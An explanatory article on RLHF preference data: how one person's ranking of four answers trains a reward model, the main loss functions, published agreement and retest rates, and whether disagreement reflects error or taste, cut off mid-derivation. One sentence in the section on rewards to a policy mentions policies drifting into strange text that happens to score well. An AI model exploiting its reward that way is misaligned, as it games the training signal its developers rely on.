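# How reliable one person's rankings of model answers are, and what their errors do to a reward model

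## How one person's ranking of four answers trains a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgement. It suits tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a clear explanation or telling a funny joke. People compare several of a language model's answers to the same prompt. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons, so that it gives any answer to a prompt a single number. Then they train the language model to produce answers with high numbers. In this last step the language model is called the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation to an action (here, a prompt to an answer).

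In one comparison format, a person, the ranker, reads four answers to a prompt and orders them from best to worst. Often nobody else ranks the same four, so the ranker's mistakes and peculiar tastes enter the data with no second ranking to reveal them. The harm depends on how the ranking is used afterwards, which a single prompt is enough to illustrate.

### From a prompt to an order

A language model generates words partly at random, so four runs on the prompt "Write a short speech for a colleague who is retiring" give four different speeches, A, B, C and D. The ranker reads the prompt and then ranks the four speeches from best to worst.

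In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick only the best of the four answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Contractors first scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, then ranked the whole set. The interface encouraged ties when two answers seemed about equally good.

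Training on the order of the answers, rather than on their marks, avoids relying on a scale that can drift. Ziegler and colleagues had tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, so that one person's 6 was another's 8. Ratings could also bunch on a few values, such as 7 and 8, which made careless work hard to detect. And they drifted during training, as people adjusted to the changing quality of the answers.

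A ranking also has no zero point, so it doesn't record how good the answers are. The order A, B, C, D is the same whether all four speeches are moving or all four are dreadful. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and all the answers may be wrong.

### What the order contains

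Four answers can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and the ranker picks one. The order A, B, C, D gives six preference pairs, each containing two answers with the better one labeled: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, and C over D.

The six judgements depend on one another. Six independent yes-or-no labels could form 2⁶ = 64 patterns, but only 24 of those fit an order. The other 40 contain a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A person who sees the speeches two at a time might well judge them in a circle, but a ranking cannot record that. So the format imposes a consistency that the ranker may not have, and the six linked pairs hold less information than six separate comparisons. Ties reduce the information further. Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs from the training data, so a ranking of four with one tie gives five pairs.

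### Three losses

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of OpenAI's procedure, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) took a model already trained on human-written examples and added a final layer that outputs one number. This number is the reward, written $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt is their margin.

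Fitting the model means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a quantity that is small when the rewards make the human judgement probable. Three losses are in use, and each is based on an assumption about how rewards turn into choices.

Ziegler and colleagues used only the top choice. If $y_b$ is the answer that the person picked, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

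The fraction is the probability that the model gives to picking $y_b$ out of the four. (The paper's printed equation lacks the minus sign it needs if training is to lower the loss.) The loss doesn't depend on how the person would have ordered the three losing speeches.

The second loss uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the chance of preferring one answer to another to be the logistic function of their margin, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A margin of zero gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to every pair in a ranking and averaged. For four answers, with $y_w$ the preferred and $y_l$ the other answer of each pair, that is

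$$-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{6 pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The third works on the whole order at once. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) traces it to Luce (1959) and Plackett (1975), hence the name Plackett–Luce. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices: take the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. With $y_{(1)}$ for the answer in first place, and so on down, the loss is

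$$-\log \prod_{k=1}^{3} \frac{e^{r(x,y_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{4} e^{r(x,y_{(j)})}}$$

The three are closely related. The first factor in the Plackett–Luce product gives exactly the best-of-four loss, and with only two answers Plackett–Luce becomes Bradley–Terry. Splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes, discards its joint structure.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared in theory fitting a reward model to the separate pairs with fitting it to the whole order. They assumed that people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model and that the true reward is a linear function of known features. Under those assumptions, both methods converge on the true reward, but fitting to the whole order is more efficient once there is a lot of data. Their proofs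 can't establish whether people actually rank this way.

None of the three losses changes if every reward for a prompt goes up by the same amount, because they depend only on the margins between rewards. Ouyang and colleagues therefore fixed the overall level before the next stage by shifting the rewards so that human-written answers averaged zero. The shift could also differ from prompt to prompt without contradicting any ranking, so rankings of speeches and rankings of recipes can't determine whether the best speech deserves a higher reward than the best recipe. That comparison depends on how the network generalises.

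### An example with four rewards

Suppose the reward model, after training on many other rankings, gives speech A a reward of 1.5, B 1.0, C 0.5 and D 0. How often would a ranker who behaves exactly as Plackett–Luce assumes produce the order A, B, C, D?

The exponentials of the four rewards are 4.48, 2.72, 1.65 and 1.00, which add up to 9.85. The ranker puts A first with probability 4.48/9.85, about 46%. The ranker then picks B from the remaining three with probability 2.72/5.37, about 51%, and C over D with probability 1.65/2.65, about 62%. Multiplying these three probabilities gives about a 14% chance of the exact order A, B, C, D.

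A, B, C, D is the most probable of the 24 orders, but the ranker still gives a different one six times out of seven. On average, nearly two of the six pairs are ranked opposite to their rewards. The complete reverse, D, C, B, A, occurs about once in 140 rankings. The model treats each ranking as one draw from a probability distribution over the possible orders. It has no term for the cause of the variation, so the effects of haste, a near tie and a liking for sentimental speeches are all recorded in the same form.

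The gaps between the rewards in the example seem wide enough to be realistic. Two rankings drawn independently from this model would put the same speech first 32% of the time. Ziegler's hired labelers, choosing the best of four, agreed with each other 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Wider gaps make rankings more consistent. If all four rewards were doubled, the exact order would appear 31% of the time.

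With the rewards held fixed, the losses respond differently to the same slip.

| Loss | Order A, B, C, D | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | 0.79 | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| Bradley–Terry, mean of six pairs | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Plackett–Luce | 1.94 | 2.23 | 2.44 |

The rows are on different scales, so only changes along a row are meaningful. Swapping C and D doesn't change the best-of-four loss, because the winner stays the same. Either swap raises the Bradley–Terry loss by the same amount, because each reverses a single pair with a margin of 0.5. The Plackett–Luce loss rises more when C and D are swapped, because no later step offsets the increase. When the ranker puts B first instead of the more likely A, the next choice becomes more predictable, because A is much the most likely pick among the three remaining speeches, and this offsets some of the increase.

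A single ranking doesn't show how large the margins between rewards should be. If training used only the retirement speeches, it could keep lowering any of these losses by pulling the rewards further apart, to 15 and 0, then 150 and 0, until the predicted probability of the observed order approached 1. The margins stay moderate because the same network also scores answers to thousands of other prompts, where people have ranked broadly similar answers in other orders, and because the engineers stop training early. One ranking per prompt shows which speech the ranker put first, but the model's estimate of how firmly the ranker would hold to that choice has to come from other prompts.

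### Keeping the six pairs together

Stopping early mattered a good deal for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues first tried the obvious way to handle rankings, which is to split them all into pairs and shuffle the pairs into one large dataset. The reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted the training comparisons in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

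The cause is that the pairs share answers. Speech A appears in three of the six, so one pass through the shuffled data updates the model on the same text three separate times, each time with a label from the same ranking. With nine answers, it would be eight times. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element and averaging them, as the factor 1/6 in the formula does. The network then computes each answer's reward once and uses it in every pair, which also saves a lot of computation. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably. They still trained for only one pass, because further passes quickly made the model worse on held-out data.

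This is a 2022 result on one model family, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any ranking split into pairs. It also suggests how much one person's ranking can influence the reward model if the training code treats it as six separate decisions.

### From rewards to a policy

The ranker's work ends once the engineers have fitted the reward model. The policy then writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model gives each answer a reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the early work, adjusts the policy to make answers with high rewards more probable. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 prompts and then trained each policy on 256,000 answers that no person ranked.

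Left to itself this process tends to wander into strange text that happens to score well, so the reward includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, with $\pi$ for the policy and $\rho$ for the starting model,

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a given $\beta$ the best possible policy has a known form: it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. This has a consequence for small margins. Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to write speech A and speech B, whose rewards differ by 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the ideal policy writes A about 148 times as often as B. Yet at that margin the Bradley–Terry model expects the ranker to prefer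 B in 38% of comparisons. A mild and unsteady preference has become a near-certain choice.

Real training falls short of this ideal. In a test where Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the optimum, training was still significantly short of it after two million samples, though training for longer closed most of the gap.

Some later methods leave out the separate reward model. Huang and colleagues describe the best known of these, direct preference optimization, which fits the policy directly to the preference pairs. It still relies on the assumptions above, because its loss is also Bradley–Terry, with $\beta \log(\pi/\rho)$ in place of the reward. A ranker's order therefore enters the loss in the same way.

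### Why four answers and one ranker, and what datasets do now

Both choices reduce the reading needed for each comparison. Ziegler and colleagues showed four options because a person has to read and understand the prompt before judging any answer, and can then judge all four after reading it once. Ouyang and colleagues gave a similar reason for using four to nine answers, which was to speed up the collection of comparisons. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and requires reading the prompt once and four answers. Judging those pairs one at a time would require reading the prompt six times and twelve answers. However, the ranker has to hold four texts in mind at once. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same tradeoff, in which rankings burden the annotator more than single pairs do but carry richer information.

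Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, "for cost reasons". On a fixed budget, getting a second ranking for every prompt halves the number of prompts. They listed the single labelling as a limitation and wrote that repeated labels could help find the cases where their contractors disagreed. Preference data is still expensive. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract, and mentions that many new teams skip human data and use an AI model's judgements instead.

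Current public datasets mostly differ from InstructGPT's. Lambert says the most common format is now two answers side by side with a scale for how much better one is. Before training, engineers often reduce that rating to which answer was better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, 87 participants chose between two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some datasets still use rankings. For the Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes, 3,603 people in five countries ranked answers and were told to go only by their own preferences. The large companies' private practices are mostly unknown, and Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the whole process.

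Several recent datasets also include judgments from more than one person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one in which two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged every pair. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings per answer, for 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts, to study how preferences vary between people. Few could afford a training set with that many ratings per answer.

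Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer as the largest recent line of human preference data released for models. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) sent each pair of answers to three to five annotators, who chose among six strengths of preference from "much better" one way to "much better" the other. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair. They dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those three differed widely, as well as the pairs whose average rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples. That left 7,118 pairs. By contrast, a team with one ranker per prompt can't apply either filter, because it has only one judgement of each pair and so can't measure disagreement. It would have trained on all the pairs that Wang and colleagues discarded as too uncertain, and given each a firm label.

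## Error, taste and agreement between rankers

A ranker puts speech C above speech A, although almost everyone else would put A first. The ranker may have skimmed A, or may prefer C. The label is the same either way, but error and taste need different remedies, so it helps to define them separately and ask what evidence could distinguish them.

### A careful ranker and a careless one

A ranker's settled preference is the order they would arrive at with enough time and attention. A ranking error is a departure from that order, caused for example by haste, fatigue or a near tie. Taste is the part of the settled preference that other competent people do not share.

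Nobody can observe a settled preference directly, so researchers measure agreement. Repeat agreement is how often a person gives the same judgement when asked again later, without seeing their first judgement. Between-person agreement is how often two people give the same judgement on the same answers. Validity, which is separate from agreement, is the extent to which the judgements measure what the people collecting them want to measure.

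Suppose two rankers, Ruth and Leo, compare pairs of answers, and most competent readers would agree on which answer in each pair is better. Ruth reads everything twice and never marks an answer by mistake, but she dislikes sentiment and loves dry jokes, so on 30% of pairs she prefers the answer that most readers don't. Leo would agree with most readers on every pair if he read carefully, but he skims and marks the wrong answer on a random 30% of pairs.

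Ruth and Leo each agree with the usual preference 70% of the time. If they judge the same pairs again a month later, Ruth makes the same judgement on every pair, while Leo matches his earlier judgement on only 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²).

Whose labels are more valid depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for labels: extending the designers' own judgement, supplying evidence about which answers are good, and carrying authority of their own. If Ruth is training a writing assistant for herself, her labels have authority, and the reward model should learn her odd tastes. If a company wants a model for the general public, Leo is probably the better choice, because his random slips partly cancel over many prompts, while Ruth's dislike of sentiment biases her rankings in the same direction every time.

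High agreement doesn't guarantee validity either. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, cite an example from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999). Researchers at UCLA wrote detailed rules for sorting television programmes by how violent they were. The coders who applied the rules agreed well, but their results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime show, a grouping few viewers would have chosen.

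### What one ranking per prompt leaves open

A little algebra shows why one ranking per prompt can't separate error from taste. Let $t$ be the share of pairs on which a ranker's settled preference is the reverse of the usual one, and let $e$ be the share on which the ranker slips. If slips are independent of taste, a label contradicts the usual preference with probability

$$t(1-e) + e(1-t)$$

The two shares don't simply add, because a slip on a pair where the ranker's taste is unusual restores the usual label. Ruth has $t = 0.3$ and $e = 0$, while Leo has $t = 0$ and $e = 0.3$. A third ranker with $t = 0.1$ and $e = 0.25$ also departs from the usual label on 30% of pairs, as do rankers with infinitely many other combinations of $t$ and $e$.

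Asking the same person to rank the same answers twice makes it possible to separate error from taste. Two independent judgements by one ranker match with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, which doesn't depend on $t$. A second ranking by the same person therefore gives an estimate of $e$, and rankings by other people then give an estimate of $t$. With one ranking per prompt, an engineer can estimate neither. Even the 30% can't be measured, because establishing the usual preference takes other people's judgements. For this reason, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* used only datasets in which at least two independent judges had evaluated every answer.

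A long series of one person's rankings gives some evidence of whether their choices reflect taste or error. Ruth marks down sentimental speeches every time, while Leo's slips follow no pattern, so a reward model can learn to predict her labels much better than his. But Ruth's rankings alone don't show whether her taste is unusual, since most readers may dislike sentiment as much as she does. Some errors are predictable too, for instance if a tired ranker regularly favours the answer at the top of the screen.

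### One label per prompt from many people, or from one

"One label per prompt" can describe a dataset in which the prompts are divided among many people or one in which a single person ranks the answers to every prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI spread the comparisons over about 40 contractors. The labels would look the same in both cases unless the dataset recorded who gave each one.

Suppose 60% of possible rankers prefer a sentimental ending to a plain one, and a dataset contains 1,000 pairs of speeches that differ only in this respect. If many rankers divide the pairs among them, about 600 labels will favour the sentimental ending and 400 the plain one. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these labels scores the sentimental ending higher by log(600/400), or about 0.4. This mild preference combines the whole group's tastes and may not match any one ranker's.

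If Ruth ranks all 1,000 pairs and picks the plain ending in 95% of them, the fitted margin is log(950/50), about 2.9, in favour of the plain ending. The data contains no labels from other people to offset her taste.

The usual check on a reward model, which measures how many labels kept out of training it predicts correctly, makes this hard to notice. On these pairs, a perfect model of the mixed group would predict 60% of the group's labels, while a perfect model of Ruth would predict 95% of hers. Her dataset would look far cleaner, even though most people disagree with it.

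When many people share the labeling, a team can test for this. OpenAI split its InstructGPT labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the held-out labelers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups, so most of what the models had learned carried over to new people. No equivalent test exists for a dataset with only one ranker.

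Sharing the work among rankers also makes it easy to measure how often they agree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, most comparisons went to only one labeler each, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a common pool. A team with one ranker would have to hire a second to measure agreement.

### Choosing the best of four

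Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement in the setting closest to a ranking of four. In one task, labelers read an excerpt from a book and picked the most positive and happy continuation. In another, they picked the best summary of a Reddit post. For 5% of the questions, five different labelers each gave an answer. Two of the paper's authors then answered a sample of 100 of those questions.

| Who chose | Happiest continuation | Best summary |
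|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers. The appendix, which lists all the comparisons with their margins of error, gives those figures for pairs of labelers.)

Even Ziegler and colleagues, who had designed the tasks and were trying to be consistent, chose different winners nearly four times in ten. They attributed this partly to the answers, which often came from one model and were much alike. Summaries are also good or bad in several ways at once. A labeler may see clearly that one is inaccurate, another repetitive and a third incomplete, and still have to decide which fault matters least.

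The hired labelers did worse than the researchers, but carelessness may not be the whole explanation. On summaries, the labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, 46% against 38%. Given the margins of error, the difference could be chance, or the labelers may have shared a standard that the researchers did not. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers just checked whether a summary had copied its sentences from the post, a quick way to check accuracy. Labelers who share a shortcut will agree with each other, so their agreement is a poor measure of the quality the researchers had in mind.

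### Choosing between two

Published agreement rates look much higher when people choose between only two answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pairs of labelers agreed 72% of the time. On a subset where the researchers had done many comparisons themselves, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with labelers 77%. Agreement depended heavily on which summaries people were comparing, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

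The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, which had not taken the project's screening test, reached 77.3%. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. Anthropic let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* treats this as a deliberate choice to use labels as evidence from a varied crowd. On that view, 63% isn't necessarily a sign of bad labelling.

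It would be a mistake to set these percentages beside Ziegler's. Two people who choose at random agree half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four. The usual correction asks how much of the possible improvement over chance the pair achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_c$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Applied to the figures above, with chance at 25% for four options and 50% for two, it gives:

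| Who judged | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, two labelers, happiest continuation | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, two labelers, summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, two authors, summaries | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two labelers | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
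| InstructGPT, two contractors | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic, a researcher and a crowdworker | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

Both OpenAI projects on summaries used Reddit posts. Raw agreement among researchers seems to have risen from 61% to 73% from the first project to the second, but corrected agreement hardly changed. Among the hired labelers, corrected agreement did rise, from 0.28 to 0.44. For the later project, OpenAI trained them, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. Some of the gain may have come from leaving out comparisons where either person was indifferent.

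### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Kraus and Kroll recommend reporting chance-corrected scores instead of percentages. The common ones are Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for more, and Krippendorff's alpha when not everyone has judged every item. These scores estimate chance agreement from how often annotators used each label, and some versions count a near miss as partial agreement.

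Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, with two people on each pair. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Annotators could prefer either answer or neither, and the two annotators gave the same response for 59% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.40. Agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any response. An agreement percentage is therefore very hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

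Other recent figures vary with the task. In *TaP* (2025), people comparing two answers, again with ties allowed, agreed nearly 80% of the time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), new human labels matched the original ones on 81% of uncontroversial preferences and 76% of potentially controversial ones. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared each of 400 pairs of responses in conversations about dementia care, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52.

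Agreement was lower when people rated answers one at a time. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 assistant responses, and the average alpha between one worker's ratings and the mean of the others' was 0.32.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used a comparison task with four defined labels and a fixed set of criteria. Three annotators reached a kappa of 0.71 and were unanimous on 70 of 100 items. That is probably close to the best agreement people can reach when a question has a right answer and they know the rules for finding it. For a general preference between two answers, though, agreement in recent studies is not clearly higher than in those from 2020 to 2022, and a second person would still reverse roughly one judgement in four or five. None of these figures is for jokes or essays alone, where tastes may well differ more.

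### How identical tastes produce 32% agreement

It is tempting to read low agreement as proof that people want different things. The four speeches from earlier, with rewards of 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, show why that doesn't follow. Two people who choose by the Plackett–Luce model with exactly these rewards have no difference in taste at all. Each picks A with probability 0.455, B with 0.276, C with 0.167 and D with 0.102, so the chance that both pick the same speech is

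$$0.455^2 + 0.276^2 + 0.167^2 + 0.102^2 \approx 0.32$$

The two rankers pick different winners about two times out of three. By the definitions above, all of their disagreement is ranking error, most of it from near ties. They would agree 48% of the time if the rewards were twice as far apart, and 64% of the time if the rewards were three times as far apart. Any agreement rate in Ziegler's table could therefore come from people with identical tastes, depending on how difficult they find the choice.

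The same 32% could also come from differences in taste alone. Suppose 45.5% of people always put A first, 27.6% always B, 16.7% always C and 10.2% always D. Two people drawn at random would still agree 32% of the time, so no amount of data comparing different people's choices on these speeches would distinguish this population from the previous one. Asking the same people again would distinguish them, because people in the first population would match their own earlier choice 32% of the time and people in the second would match it every time. Real rankers are somewhere in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, participants who judged the same pairs again after three days favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

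Even scores corrected for chance are only roughly comparable across formats. In the example, if the two people with identical rewards judged the six pairs of speeches one by one, they would agree on 58% of them on average, which gives a corrected score of 0.17. When the same people pick the best of the same four speeches, the corrected score is 0.10.

Majority voting can raise agreement between rankers, but the gain doesn't show whether their disagreements came from error or taste. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three labels instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Suppose that every judgement, by labeler or researcher, independently matches some common preference 83% of the time. Then two individuals would agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the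 actual 77%. The other 17% of judgements could be slips or minority tastes scattered among the labelers. Majority voting suppresses both, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

### Is disagreement mostly noise?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that standard reward modelling is usually wrong to treat a dissenting label as noise around a true answer. They studied two datasets with several annotators per pair: MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair directly, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, but left out pairs where everyone had marked a tie or only a slight preference. By this count, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Agreement was low, with weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 respectively.

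To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
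| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and sensible people could prefer either. Another prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One answer introduced itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, and both are fair readings of the request.

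The best evidence that disagreement isn't just error may be the pairs on which annotators had strong, opposite preferences. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators thought one answer was significantly better while others thought the other was. Near ties should rarely produce such splits, so to explain them as error, we would have to assume that people often misread answers badly.

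The causes are less certain, because the researchers inferred them by reading the pairs. A difference in length is a plausible reason for two people to disagree, but answers also differ in length when people agree, so the difference may not have caused the disagreement. A plausible reason also doesn't show that an annotator would make the same choice next week. By leaving out pairs with only slight preferences, the researchers removed many of the cases where noise is most likely. Some disagreements in the table could also come from ranking errors, since an annotator can easily overlook a factual mistake.

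Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment gives a reason to doubt that stable tastes explain most disagreement. Their annotators judged the same material in two formats, scoring single answers in one and choosing between two answers in the other. If stable tastes were the main cause, the same two people should have disagreed about the same examples in both formats. But the sizes of their disagreements in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.2, and the sets of examples with wide disagreement overlapped by about a quarter. The comparison is imperfect because scoring one answer isn't the same as choosing between two, but the results fit better with judgements that shift with the circumstances than with fixed differences between people.

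Underspecified tasks fit neither explanation neatly. If Ruth thinks that a pretend server should introduce itself and sticks to that view, it counts as taste under the definition above, yet one more sentence of instructions might change her mind. Several projects have raised agreement this way:

- Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, told annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions when judging answers to questions about images. Unanimous verdicts on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%, and the rate of non-disagreement on which answer was better rose from 63% to 75%.
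- *Safe RLHF* (2023) separated helpfulness from safety. Agreement was 62% when crowdworkers judged both at once, 69% for helpfulness alone and 67% for safety alone.
- For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful answers, the researchers replaced criteria that they had come to see as too simple and discussed hard cases with the annotators almost daily. Over two months, agreement climbed from 60–70% to 88–92%.

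In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing their comparisons. This doesn't prove that they wanted the same thing from the start, since some may have given way to a persuasive colleague. But differences that disappear after a conversation are unlikely to be deep differences of taste.

Kraus and Kroll argue that whether disagreement is error depends on the task. When people count how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement is a mistake. When they identify sexist language, they have to draw on their own experience, so some disagreement reflects real differences between them. Even then, some of it comes from inattention and unclear instructions. Most prompts that ask for a speech or a story are closer to the subjective kind of task, so a ranker's departures from the usual order will reflect both taste and error, and agreement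 between people can't show how much of each.

Zhang and colleagues found that small margins between a reward model's scores did not identify the pairs that annotators disputed. They trained Bradley–Terry models on majority labels and measured how well small margins picked out pairs with strongly opposed preferences, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.46 in MultiPref and 0.48 in HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not help. A model that predicted both an average reward and a variance for each answer reached 0.62 and 0.58, and was just as accurate at predicting preferences. But it learned the variance from pairs that several people had judged, and a single ranker's dataset contains no such pairs.

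## Whether the same person gives the same ranking twice

Having the same person rank the same answers twice makes it possible to distinguish their errors from their tastes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on whether preference data measures real preferences, that widely used datasets rarely have one person judge the same output twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports one of the few direct measurements, a repeat agreement of 68%.

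### A retest after three days

Participants in that study supplied recent questions from their ChatGPT histories. A language model answered each question twice, once with access to personal facts about the participant and once without, and the participant chose the answer they would rather receive. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

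| First preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The researchers considered the slight preferences too unsteady to test a reward model on, so they used only the strong ones. The gap between the two groups is in the expected direction, but the samples are small and its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points, so it could be chance. I find the top row more surprising, since people failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

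The overall figure has a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 79%. That interval is too narrow because it treats the 75 comparisons as independent, although they came from only ten people. If results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to about 54% to 82%.

Other features of the study could have raised or lowered the figure. The researchers had screened the pairs for substantial differences between the answers, so someone ranking four similar drafts from one model might be less consistent. Three days is also short enough for some people to remember their choices, which would raise agreement. But the scale offered "about the same", and the researchers counted a repeat as agreement only if the person preferred the same answer both times, so some of the 24 misses may be ties rather than reversals.

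### From repeat agreement to a flip rate

The flip rate, which matters for the reward model, is the share of preference pairs whose label is the reverse of the ranker's settled preference. Repeat agreement of 68% doesn't imply a flip rate of 32%, because only one of two differing judgements departs from the settled preference, and two matching judgements may both be wrong.

Suppose that every pair has the same chance $e$ of a flipped label, and that errors on the two occasions are independent. As with Leo, repeat agreement $a$ is then

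$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

Solving for $e$, and taking the answer below one half, gives

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With $a = 0.68$, the square root is 0.6 and the flip rate is 20%.

Suppose instead that the ranker is certain about some pairs and in effect tosses a coin on the remaining share $q$. The ranker always repeats the same choice on the certain pairs and repeats it half the time on the others, so the agreement rate is $a = 1 - q/2$. Agreement of 68% then requires $q = 0.64$. Half of the coin tosses go against whatever faint preference the ranker has, so the flip rate is $q/2$, or 32%.

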